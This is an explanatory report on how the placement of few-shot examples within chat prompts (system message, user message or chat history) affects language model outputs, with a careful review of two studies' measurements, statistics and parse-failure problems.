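# Where few-shot examples are placed in a chat prompt, and what this means for evaluating prompts and models

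## Messages, roles and the places an example can go

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by including a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives. An example, also called a demonstration or a shot, is an input together with its correct output, such as a news headline and its category. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take their prompt as a list of messages, so the prompt's writer must also decide which message the examples go in. The placement of the examples is the part of the prompt where they appear.

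Moving the same examples to a different place in the prompt can change a model's accuracy. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five examples from the start of the prompt to the end. One small model, Qwen 1.5B, sorted 76% of news articles correctly with the examples at the start and 56% with them at the end. A single accuracy figure for that model therefore measures its performance with only one placement of the examples.

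### Few-shot prompting before chat models

The practice became widely known with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did not change the weights. They wrote the examples into the prompt, added one more input without its output, and let the model continue the text. They used the term in-context learning for picking up a task from the prompt.

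The GPT-3 paper separated three settings by the number of examples. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit. For GPT-3 that was typically 10 to 100, because the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses these three terms and describes few-shot learning as giving the model a pattern that maps inputs to outputs.

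Examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Some of the benefit of examples has little to do with knowledge. LAMBADA, another test in the same work, asks for the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow. With several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the models need several examples to recognize the pattern. So examples can show both what the task is and what an answer should look like. Placement seems most likely to disrupt the second function, since an answer in a chat has a fixed place of its own.

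The GPT-3 researchers drew examples at random from a task's training data and joined them with one or two line breaks. The prompts had no messages, and nothing labeled some text as the developer's and some as the model's.

### From one text to a list of messages

Roles were introduced with models trained for conversation, at first as ordinary words in the text. Anthropic's older Text Completions interface expected one long text in which the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" began alternate turns. The newer interface takes a list of messages, each with its role as a separate piece of data. Microsoft's *Prompt engineering* guide describes the same contrast between a completion prompt, which has no distinct parts, and a chat prompt, which is an array of messages with system, user and assistant roles.

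The system message normally comes first. The developer of an application writes it, and it sets the task and the rules. User messages hold what the end user types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. (Names vary a little. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide speaks of a developer message where most others speak of a system message, and compares developer and user messages to a function and the arguments passed to it.)

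Roles also carry different authority. OpenAI's models give developer messages priority over user messages, under rules that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a similar rule for Claude, which treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the application's operator, and follows the system message when the two conflict. Few-shot examples rarely create such conflicts, but they contain answers, and the role attached to an answer affects whose answer it appears to be.

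### How a chat template makes one string

A chat model does not receive a list. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, every such model continues a sequence of tokens, just as GPT-3 did, and a conversion step has to come first. The chat template is the rule for that conversion, and makers of open models usually supply one with the model. In a typical case it works like this:

1. The developer's program builds a list of messages, each consisting of a role and some text.
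2. The template goes through the list in order. Before each message it writes a marker that opens a turn and names the role, and after the text it writes a marker that closes the turn.
3. After the last message it writes the marker that opens an assistant turn, with nothing behind it. This is the generation prompt.
4. A tokenizer cuts the resulting string into tokens.
5. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until it produces a marker that ends its turn.

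The model receives each message's role as a few extra tokens, which are its only indication of who wrote the message. These tokens have an effect only because, in training, rules followed the system marker, requests followed the user marker, and replies followed the assistant marker. Hugging Face warns, for example, that if a developer leaves out the generation prompt, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

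Chat models have never shared one agreed set of markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, but their templates turn the same list of messages into different strings. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers and puts no label on the reply, while Zephyr-7B's template names the speaker at the start of every turn.

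*Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), a Hugging Face community article, tests how much the markers matter by themselves. It compares seven open models' scores on IFEval with and without each model's chat template. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word count. All seven models scored higher with the template, and Zephyr-7B improved the most, by 39%. The 95% confidence intervals were only about 3 to 4 points either side. The prompts were zero-shot and the models are now old, so the result doesn't directly show where examples should go. It does show that a few tokens with no information about the task can change a score a lot.

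### One headline in five prompts

Suppose the task is to classify news items as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, the four categories in AG News, a standard collection of news articles. The prompt has an instruction, two examples and one item to classify, a headline about a chip maker. The headline could plausibly be Business or Sci/Tech, so the examples might affect which label the model chooses.

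Cobbina and Zhou define the first four placements below. They did not test the fifth, chat history, in which the examples look like questions the model has already answered. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting*, a guide to a widely used programming library, gives two basic options: separate messages of this kind, or a block of text in the system message.

| Placement | System message | Messages in between | Last user message |
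|---|---|---|---|
| Start of system message | Item: Phone maker reports record profit. Category: Business. Item: Striker scores twice in cup final. Category: Sports. Classify each item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Reply with the category only. | None | Item: Chip maker recalls faulty processors. Category: |
| End of system message | Classify each item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Reply with the category only. Item: Phone maker reports record profit. Category: Business. Item: Striker scores twice in cup final. Category: Sports. | None | Item: Chip maker recalls faulty processors. Category: |
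| Start of user message | Classify each item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Reply with the category only. | None | Item: Phone maker reports record profit. Category: Business. Item: Striker scores twice in cup final. Category: Sports. Item: Chip maker recalls faulty processors. Category: |
| End of user message | Classify each item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Reply with the category only. | None | Item: Chip maker recalls faulty processors. Category: (to be filled in). Item: Phone maker reports record profit. Category: Business. Item: Striker scores twice in cup final. Category: Sports. |
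| Chat history | Classify each item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Reply with the category only. | Four messages: the phone maker item from the user, the single word Business from the assistant, the striker item from the user, the single word Sports from the assistant | Item: Chip maker recalls faulty processors. Category: |

Without their role markers, three of these prompts are the same text. The end of system message, start of user message and chat history placements all put the instruction first, then the phone maker, the striker and the chip maker. If a model answers differently across these three, the cause must be the role markers and turn boundaries. The other two placements also change the order, so a comparison that includes them mixes two possible causes unless the experimenter chooses carefully which pairs to compare.

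When the examples are at the start of the system message, the model processes two labeled headlines before it reaches the instruction that explains what the labels are for. Cobbina and Zhou partly address this with a lead-in sentence that tells the model to use the demos as examples. The labels appear to come from the developer. The whole instruction and a turn boundary separate the last example from the chip maker item. That gap is only fourteen words here, but it grows with the length of the system message, which can run to several pages in a real product.

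Moving the block of examples to the end of the system message keeps the same apparent author and puts the instruction first. Only the turn boundary then separates the last example from the item. In both system placements, the examples are plain text inside one message, without their own turn markers, so the developer has to show where each one begins and which part is the answer. OpenAI's guide does this in a sentiment task by putting XML-style tags around every review and every label.

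When the examples are at the start of the user message, the end user appears to supply the labels along with the question. A line break, rather than a turn boundary, separates the striker headline from the chip maker headline, so the model has to work out from the text that two of the three headlines are already labelled. Placement also affects an example's authority. If an example had the label "Tech", which is not on the instruction's list, that label would rank below the instruction under OpenAI's and Anthropic's priority rules, whereas it would have the same rank if the example were in the system message.

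The end of the user message is the only placement where the question comes before the examples, so the last label before the model's reply is the striker's. The examples again appear to come from the user. Cobbina and Zhou also add the phrase "Answer this question" before the item in this template only, so their four prompts differ slightly in wording.

In chat history, unlike in the first four placements, the model itself appears to have written the labels. In those four placements, an example's label follows the word "Category:" within the same message, but the model's real answer comes after one marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. In chat history, the same markers separate every example from its label, so the examples have exactly the same form as the exchange the model is about to complete, including the one-word reply. GPT-3's plain-text prompts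 also had this property, because the last input looked just like the earlier ones. Among chat prompts, only the history placement fully keeps it.

The drawback is that invented turns look like real ones, because nothing marks them as examples. LangChain suggests giving these messages names such as "example_user" and "example_assistant", so that the model can distinguish them from the actual conversation.

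### Limits that models and interfaces impose

Not every model offers all five places. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* covers the open Gemma models up to version 3, which have only a user role and a model role. Developers have to put system-level instructions in the first user message. For these models, placing examples at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message produces practically the same string, so an experiment cannot find a difference between the two. When the examples are placed in chat history, the instruction ends up in the same message as the phone maker headline, two exchanges before the real question. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes a system role and new turn markers, which make the comparison possible for that version. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, is an intermediate case because its template wraps the system text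 in its own markers but puts it inside the first user turn.

The other common constraint is that user and assistant turns alternate, which matters mainly for chat history. Anthropic trains Claude models on alternating turns, according to its *Create a Message*, and the interface merges consecutive messages of the same role into one. If a developer sent the two example headlines as consecutive user messages, the interface would merge them without warning. Other templates are stricter. The modified Gemma template that the Hugging Face user lunahr posted in *System prompts CAN be enabled with this model* stops with an error unless the turns alternate.

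Developers using Claude can write the earlier assistant messages themselves, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* as of December 2026. However, models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation reject a list that ends with an assistant message, so the developer can no longer begin the real reply with text such as "Category:" for the model to complete. The opening system text goes in a separate field outside the list of messages. On a number of recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, a system message may also appear later in the list if it follows a user turn. This creates a sixth place for examples, after the question but with the developer's authority.

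Vendors differ on whether developers should keep a model's earlier reasoning in the chat history. For Gemma 4, Google tells developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns before sending the conversation back, so a hand-written turn containing only "Business" looks like any other past turn. Anthropic asks developers to return Claude's earlier messages unchanged, and these can include blocks of reasoning that a hand-written turn lacks. Examples in which the model calls a tool (an outside program) are even harder to write as messages. LangChain warns that some models require a tool result immediately after every tool call, which can force developers to invent dummy results, and that these can worsen some models' output.

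Providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it matches a recent request, so OpenAI recommends putting reusable content at the beginning. Examples in the system message, at the start of the user message or in the history can get this discount if they stay the same from one request to the next, but examples after the question cannot, because the question changes every time.

There is still no agreed convention for where examples go. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says they typically go in the developer message, while OpenAI's *Prompting* page advises keeping them in user messages. The *Chat Templates* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a testing program, describes a third option, alternating turns, as the default when a chat template is on. If a developer puts examples in the developer message and compares the results with a model's score from that default setup, the two results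 come from different prompts.

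## What a placement effect is and how to measure it

A placement effect is a change in a model's output caused only by moving an unchanged block of examples within the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou define it slightly more narrowly, as a change in the model's performance on a set of questions. But a model can change many of its answers and still get the same score, so defining the effect by output is safer.

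When measuring a placement effect, only the position of the examples changes. Their wording, labels, order and punctuation stay the same, and so does the rest of the prompt. Several better-known effects appear when one of these changes too.

### Effects that are easy to confuse with placement

The choice of examples has an effect separate from the effect of their placement. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes the choice of examples from their order and the design of the template, and calls choice the most critical of the three. If a developer replaces the striker headline with one about a chip factory, the model may well label the chip maker's recall differently, wherever the examples are placed.

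Researchers have known since the GPT-3 era that the order of examples within the block affects results. Zhao and colleagues found this in 2021, and research from the same year showed that models tend to predict answers that appear toward the end of the prompt, according to the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024). Lu and colleagues reordered identical examples in 2022, and *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) sums up this line of work as showing swings from state-of-the-art accuracy to near-random guessing. The terminology can be confusing. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "positional bias" to refer to where a faulty example sits within the sequence, and cites Cobbina and Zhou for the term, although they kept the sequence fixed and moved all of it.

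In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test example order and placement separately. The models rate sentences from movie reviews on a scale from very negative to very positive, with 25 labeled sentences as examples. One test shuffles the examples. Another keeps their order and puts them before the sentence to rate, after it, or half on each side. The half-and-half version splits the block of examples, so it doesn't fit the strict definition of a placement effect. The overall placement figure for each model still includes this version, because it counts an item as changed if any of the three versions produces a different answer.

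Wording and punctuation also matter. In the same study, replacing the colon after "Sentence" and "Label" with a space lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 5.5 points on average. Someone rewriting a prompt to move its examples can easily make a change like this by accident.

The last thing to rule out is noise, meaning differences between runs of an identical prompt. Experimenters usually reduce it by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable token. Some noise can remain even then. *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning about this in Anthropic's documentation, and a test in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. (A one-word label leaves less room for such differences than a long text.) Some models don't offer the setting, including GPT-5,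 according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

Wang and colleagues measured noise by running the same prompt twice at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its 200 answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16%. When they reversed the numbering of the labels, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 21%, which is not clearly more than its noise. They measured placement only at temperature 0 and assumed there was no noise there, without running the prompts twice to check. They also sent their requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that chooses which provider runs the model, so their placement figures contain an unknown amount of noise, probably small for most of the models.

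So the fair comparison for a change of placement is a second run of the original prompt. Only changes beyond those seen in the second run are a placement effect.

### What each comparison isolates

Moving the block of examples usually changes more than one property of the prompt. Four comparisons come close to changing only one property, or at least make clear what else changes.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
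|---|---|---|
| End of system message and start of user message | The side of the turn boundary on which the examples stand, and so who appears to have written them | The order of all the text |
| Start and end of system message | Whether the examples come before or after the instruction, and how far they are from the question | The apparent author |
| Start and end of user message | Whether the examples come before or after the question, and what the model reads last | The apparent author |
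| Start of user message and chat history | Who appears to have written the labels, and the turn boundaries around every label | The order of all the text |

The cleanest test compares placing the examples at the end of the system message with placing them at the start of the user message, because any difference beyond noise must come from the role boundary.

The two placements in the user message are harder to compare fairly. In Wang and colleagues' version with the examples last, the sentence to rate comes first, followed by an empty "Label:" and then 25 labeled sentences, so the prompt ends without a request for an answer. Accuracy could drop because of the order or because of the missing request. Ending both prompts with the same request would separate the two effects. Cobbina and Zhou's extra phrase "Answer this question" adds another small difference.

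Putting few-shot examples in the chat history always changes more than one thing. A chat template uses the same tokens to mark a message's author and its boundaries, so an experimenter cannot attribute the labels to the assistant without also putting boundaries around them.

Comparing placements that are further apart combines the effects of several changes. For example, Qwen 1.5B scored 76% on AG News with the examples at the start of the system message and 56% with them at the end of the user message. It scored 73% and 69% with the two placements in between. Moving the examples past the instruction lowered accuracy by 3 points, moving them across the turn boundary lowered it by 4, and moving them past the question lowered it by 13. The first two drops amount to only six and eight answers out of 200.

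### The measures and their baselines

Four quantities describe what happens when a placement replaces some baseline prompt:

- Accuracy change = accuracy under the placement − accuracy under the baseline.
- Prediction change = items whose predicted answer differs ÷ all items.
- Improved share = items wrong under the baseline and right under the placement ÷ all items.
- Regressed share = items right under the baseline and wrong under the placement ÷ all items.

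With a shared baseline, the accuracy change equals the improved share minus the regressed share, and the prediction change equals the sum of those two shares plus the share of items that go from one wrong answer to another.

Free-text answers, such as summaries, almost never match word for word, so Cobbina and Zhou count a summary as changed if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, moves by more than 0.05. Two summaries with different content count as the same if they overlap equally with the reference.

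The baseline has to be named because it determines what the effect measures. Comparing with zero-shot shows whether examples in a given place help at all, while comparing with a default placement shows whether moving them matters. Cobbina and Zhou define accuracy change relative to zero-shot but prediction change relative to placing the examples at the start of the user message, so the two relations don't connect their two main measures.

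Their detailed tables show how much confusion this can cause. According to the captions, the tables compare every placement with the start of the user message. But the row for that placement shows changes, such as 19.5% of AG News answers for Qwen 1.5B, though comparing a prompt with itself should give zero. The results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, don't fit a zero-shot baseline either. Subtracting the net changes from the accuracies gives an average baseline of about 69% over the ten models, while the paper reports zero-shot accuracy of 33.6%. Examples at the start of the user message gain nothing on average over the first figure, but 35 points over the second.

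A smaller problem is that prediction change in the classification and multiple-choice tables equals the improved share plus the regressed share. This leaves out items that changed from one wrong answer to another, so the tables understate prediction change as Cobbina and Zhou define it.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model classifies 200 news items with the examples in placement A and again with them in placement B. It gets 160 right each time, but the two sets of 160 items are different.

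| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 130 | 30 |
| Wrong under A | 30 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% under both placements, so the accuracy change is zero. With A as the baseline, the improved share is 15% and the regressed share is 15%. Each of the 60 items in those two cells has one right answer and one wrong answer, so at least 30% of predictions differ. The ten items that are wrong both times may also have changed label, so the prediction change is between 30% and 35%.

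*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for checking chip designs, adds a useful ratio, the number of losses divided by the number of answers that were originally right. Here that is 30 out of 160, so switching from A to B breaks 19% of the answers that used to be right, which the two accuracies alone don't show.

Two placements can have equal accuracy and still produce different answers on many items. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) work out a limit for a related case, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. An item whose answer changes must be wrong under at least one order, so the number of changed items can't exceed the total number of wrong answers across the orders. The same reasoning works for placement. If two placements each have 80% accuracy, each gets 20% of items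 wrong, so anywhere from 0 to 40% of predictions could differ. At 95% accuracy, the maximum is 10%. Accuracy can never change by more than the share of predictions that change.

Scores can also hide changes between repeated runs of one prompt. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which tests AI agents that fill in forms, found that the variance of the score understated how many individual cases changed outcome. The 30% in the example should therefore be compared with the noise between runs. If a second run of placement A gave different results from the first on 25% of items, most of the apparent effect would be noise, even though all three runs might score 80%.

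### A score far below chance

The definition is hard to apply to Cohere 8B, one of the small models that Cobbina and Zhou tested. The model answered between 92% and 94% of the MMLU questions correctly when the examples were in any of the three places before the question, but 5% when they came after it.

MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 50 of 200 right. Cohere 8B got about ten (5%). Poor reasoning cannot easily explain this, because a model that understood nothing, or that ignored the question and copied the letter of the last example, would still score near 25%. To score 5% by choosing letters, a model would have to know enough to avoid the right ones.

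The more likely explanation is parse failure, which occurs when the scoring program cannot extract a valid answer from the model's output. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) define a parser that maps each output to either a label or a special failure value. The parse failure rate is the share of outputs that get the failure value. Cobbina and Zhou's program looks for a JSON field (a named slot in structured text), then for an option's letter or text, then for a phrase such as "Answer:", and labels any remaining output "other". It also cuts multiple-choice outputs off after 50 tokens, so a model that begins by discussing the examples may never reach its answer.

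By a rough calculation, at least 80% of outputs failed to give a valid letter, if those that did give one were at least as accurate as guessing. If the valid ones were 93% accurate, as with the examples at the start of the user message, about 95% failed. These figures are inferences, because the tables do not separate failures from wrong letters. Scores near chance are ambiguous for the same reason. Llama 3 3B scored 23% with the examples last, which could mean that it was guessing, or that 60% of its outputs failed and the rest were 57% accurate.

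A parse failure can come from the parser as well as the model. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) traces a 76-point accuracy gap in a security task to a mismatch in the name of one field. Dwivedi and Soni raised Llama 3.3 70B's F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances two kinds of error) on AG News from 0.256 to 0.785 by changing the parser. The cause they give is doubtful, though, because the first parser, as printed, would have read their sample of a failed output correctly. Scoring errors can also occur after an answer is extracted. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) found that pattern-matching lowered Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice accuracy by 23 points. Parse failures accounted for less than one point, and the rest came from answers that the program extracted but matched wrongly.

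The collapse of Cohere 8B counts as a placement effect under the definition, because the output changed when the examples moved (setting aside the three added words). Whether it matters depends on how the output is used. For a developer whose software reads the JSON field, an answer that the software can't find is as useless as a wrong one, so the 5% is the relevant number. A researcher who wants to measure the model's knowledge of law or chemistry learns almost nothing from it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues share the researcher's view that following a format is a real skill but should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. Someone who reads the replies in a chat window might not notice a problem if the right answer is there in some other form.

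Evaluators disagree about how to count these outputs. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical exams, scores them as wrong, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can gain by skipping hard ones. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out, which hardly matters there because 99.9% of outputs could be scored. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also leaves them out, on the grounds that they reflect problems with the model and not with the parser, though that seems a better reason to count them.

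How an evaluator treats unreadable outputs can decide whether a placement effect appears. If about 95% of Cohere 8B's outputs were unreadable and an evaluator dropped them, the model would score about 93% on the ten or so remaining questions, and the accuracy scores would no longer show the largest placement effect in Cobbina and Zhou's multiple-choice results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates its error rates three times, once counting unreadable outputs as positive, once counting them as negative and once dropping them. Prediction change also needs a rule for these outputs. The simplest is to treat "no valid answer" as another label, so that an item that goes from B to an unreadable output counts as changed.

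## Examples in the system message or the user message

Two studies from 2025 moved few-shot examples between the system message and the user message. When the order of the text stayed the same, accuracy changed by about one percentage point on average and was usually higher with the examples in the system message. Accuracy changed more for individual models, and not always in the same direction. Placing the examples after the question lowered accuracy much more, mostly in small models.

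### Moving only the boundary

*LLM Shots* (Halil, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of the boundary between the system message and the user message. Every prompt had the instruction first, then the examples, then the question, and only the position of the boundary changed. With four examples, there are seven possible positions: before the instruction, after it, after each example, and after the question. Using zero to four examples gave 25 configurations.

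The researchers ran 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. BoolQ has yes/no questions, and in PIQA the model picks the better of two solutions to an everyday physical problem. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. In SQuAD-v2, the model must quote the answer from a paragraph or report that the paragraph doesn't contain it.

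The table gives each configuration's score over all models and datasets, relative to the average of the configurations with the same number of examples.

| Contents of the user message | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.2% | +0.3% | 0.0% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| All examples and the question | – | −0.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% | −0.4% |
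| Last three examples and the question | – | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Last two examples and the question | – | – | – | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Last example and the question | – | – | +0.4% | −0.2% | +0.4% |
| Only the question | −0.8% | +1.0% | +0.8% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| Nothing | +0.6% | −1.1% | −0.7% | −0.7% | −0.5% |

These percentages come from normalized totals that Halil and colleagues published without explaining the normalization. The totals in every column average 4,800, which is what 12 models and four datasets would give if each model-dataset pair averaged 100.

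Whenever there were examples, leaving only the question in the user message gave the best total. It beat the fairest comparison, the second row, where only the examples move to the user message and the instruction stays in the system message, by 1.3% to 1.8%, or about one point for a model that scores 70%. The advantage seems to depend on keeping the examples together with the instruction. With four examples, moving just the last one into the user message cut the advantage from 1.4% to 0.4%. The advantage doesn't come from putting the instruction in the system message, because the same split between instruction and question came last when there were no examples.

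Every column has the same average, so the totals can't show how many examples work best. Halil and colleagues recommend two or four, partly because the configurations vary least in those columns, but that only means the boundary made less difference there.

They also tested whether the splits differed by more than chance. For right-or-wrong answers they used Cochran's Q, a test for several sets of answers to the same questions. For SQuAD-v2 they used analysis of variance on F1 scores, which here measure word overlap with the correct answer. The p-value was below 0.05 in 40% of the experiments. If the boundary never mattered, about 5% would be that low by chance, so at least some of the effects are almost certainly real. The researchers mention no correction for running many tests, so perhaps one in eight of the significant results is a false positive.

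A significant result doesn't prove that moving the examples made the difference, either. Cochran's Q compares all the splits at once, including the two extremes where the instruction or the question moves too. In some of the system-only cases on BoolQ, where the question is also in the system message, GPT-4o-mini answered False to every question. All four BoolQ examples have the answer True, so it wasn't copying them. One possible reason for its answers is that the user message, where questions normally appear, was empty.

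A collapse like this can distort the averages. If GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on BoolQ fell by half in one configuration, that configuration's total would drop by roughly 45 points out of 4,800, or 0.9%, which is about the size of the whole deficit in the bottom row of the table. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, putting everything in the system message was one of the two configurations that consistently beat the baseline, which had no examples and put everything in the user message.

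Gemma 2 9B was the only model that Halil and colleagues singled out as stable on all four datasets. They were unsure why, but suspected its post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gemma 2's lack of a system role offers a simpler explanation, since it means all the splits produce nearly the same string of tokens. If that explains the stability, Gemma is an accidental control, because the effect largely disappears in a model with no boundary between system and user messages.

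The effect also depended on the task. The Qwen models were sensitive to the split on BoolQ but hardly at all on SQuAD-v2, where scores varied least across configurations. On PIQA the differences were usually below 5 points, though most models already scored above 90% and had little room to improve.

The study's main weakness is its examples. Each dataset had one fixed set of four. Halil and colleagues advise showing both answers in yes/no tasks, but all four of their BoolQ examples have the answer True. All four MMLU-Pro examples are mathematics problems, although the benchmark covers many subjects. On that benchmark, adding a single example could turn a gain into a loss, so a different split might well have scored best with other examples. Halil and colleagues also don't report a second run of an unchanged prompt, so we don't know how much scores vary between identical runs.

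The paper's one-line advice is to put the question in the user message and everything else in the system message, with two or four examples, or none for GPT models. Its discussion section is more cautious and suggests testing the split case by case.

### Moving the examples past the instruction and the question

Three months later, Cobbina and Zhou tested the four placements described earlier. They presented the effect as new and did not cite the earlier study. They used ten open models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always gave five examples. To save memory, they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each. The compression probably doesn't cause the sensitivity to placement, since Halil and colleagues saw negligible differences between compressed and uncompressed versions of the same models.

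The eight tasks included AG News, MMLU, ARC (multiple-choice questions from school science), and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). The other four were SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and CNN/DailyMail and XSum (both summarizing news articles).

Here are the accuracies on AG News and MMLU in percent, with the smallest models first.

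| Model | AG News: start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user | MMLU: start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 76 | 73 | 69 | 56 | 50 | 56 | 50 | 38 |
| Llama 3 3B | 76 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 83 | 80 | 81 | 81 | 40 | 45 | 46 | 29 |
| Qwen 7B | 82 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 41 |
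| Cohere 8B | 82 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Cohere 32B | 76 | 88 | 86 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Mistral 8×7B | 77 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 57 | 59 | 56 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84 | 83 | 84 | 81 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen 72B | 81 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 81 | 82 |

On MMLU, the first three placements give similar results for most models, but placing the examples at the end of the user message is often far worse. On AG News, even that placement makes little difference to most models. Qwen 1.5B, whose scores opened this report, is the extreme case. Moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message lowers scores by an average of 2.3 points with Qwen 1.5B included and 1.1 points without it.

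The results are similar for most of the other tasks when the published scores are averaged over all ten models. The scores for summaries are ROUGE-L, multiplied here by 100.

| Task | Start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| ARC | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD, exact match | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
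| CNN/DailyMail | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
| XSum | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

Comparing the end of the system message with the start of the user message repeats the first study's test. On the four tasks with short answers, scores are 0.7 to 1.3 points higher with the examples in the system message. The first study found a similar advantage of about one point, using mostly different models and questions. For summaries the advantage disappears, and on XSum scores are slightly higher with the examples in the user message.

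The better placement varies between models, which the average doesn't show. Across AG News, ARC and MMLU there are 30 such comparisons. Scores were higher with the examples in the system message in 17 of them, higher with the examples in the user message in nine, and tied in four. The largest gap is 6 points. Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3 3B did better with the examples in the system message on all three tasks, while Llama 3 70B did better with them in the user message on all three.

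Cobbina and Zhou's scores support placing examples somewhere before the question, but they don't strongly support the paper's conclusion that the start of the prompt is best. On AG News, ARC and MMLU, examples at the end of the system message have a higher average score than examples at the start. On XSum, the start of the system message is the worst of the three placements before the question.

Their statistical tests on MMLU gave the same result. They compared each pair of placements with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences across the ten models consistently favor one placement. After correction for multiple tests, the three placements before the question did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.41, 0.43 and 1.00), but each was significantly better than the end of the user message (p between 0.02 and 0.04). With only ten models, the test could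 easily miss a one-point difference, so it doesn't show that those three placements are equivalent.

### Errors and doubtful scores in the second study

Each score is based on 200 questions. The appendix describes drawing questions and examples with five different random seeds, but also says that all experiments used seed 42. The scores are consistent with a single seed, since all 40 exact-match scores on SQuAD are multiples of 0.5 points, the value of one answer in 200. Averages over five samples could be any multiple of 0.1. So each task apparently had one sample of questions and one set of five examples.

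That is too few questions to measure small effects in a single model. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong when the examples move, differences of up to about 4 points could arise by chance with 200 questions, compared with about 2 points with the 1,000 questions that Halil and colleagues used. In the table of models, most differences between the first three placements are smaller than 4 points.

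The MNLI scores provide almost no evidence about whether placement affects accuracy, because all 40 lie between 29% and 36%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Poor ability can't plausibly explain these scores, since Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B do no better than Qwen 1.5B, although both exceed 90% on ARC. With the examples at the start of the system message, Llama 3 70B changed 30% of its answers from wrong to right and 28.5% from right to wrong, compared with its baseline. Only about a third of the baseline answers were right, so the model lost most of its correct answers and gained about as many new ones. Swapped labels in the examples or the answer key could produce this pattern, but the published tables can't confirm it.

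Cohere 8B's fall on MMLU from more than 90% to 5% probably reflects parse failures (see the previous section). Mistral 8×7B probably had the same problem, since it scored 12% with the examples last, also far below the 25% expected from guessing. Without these two models, moving the examples from the start of the user message to after the question lowers the average score by 13 points instead of 24.

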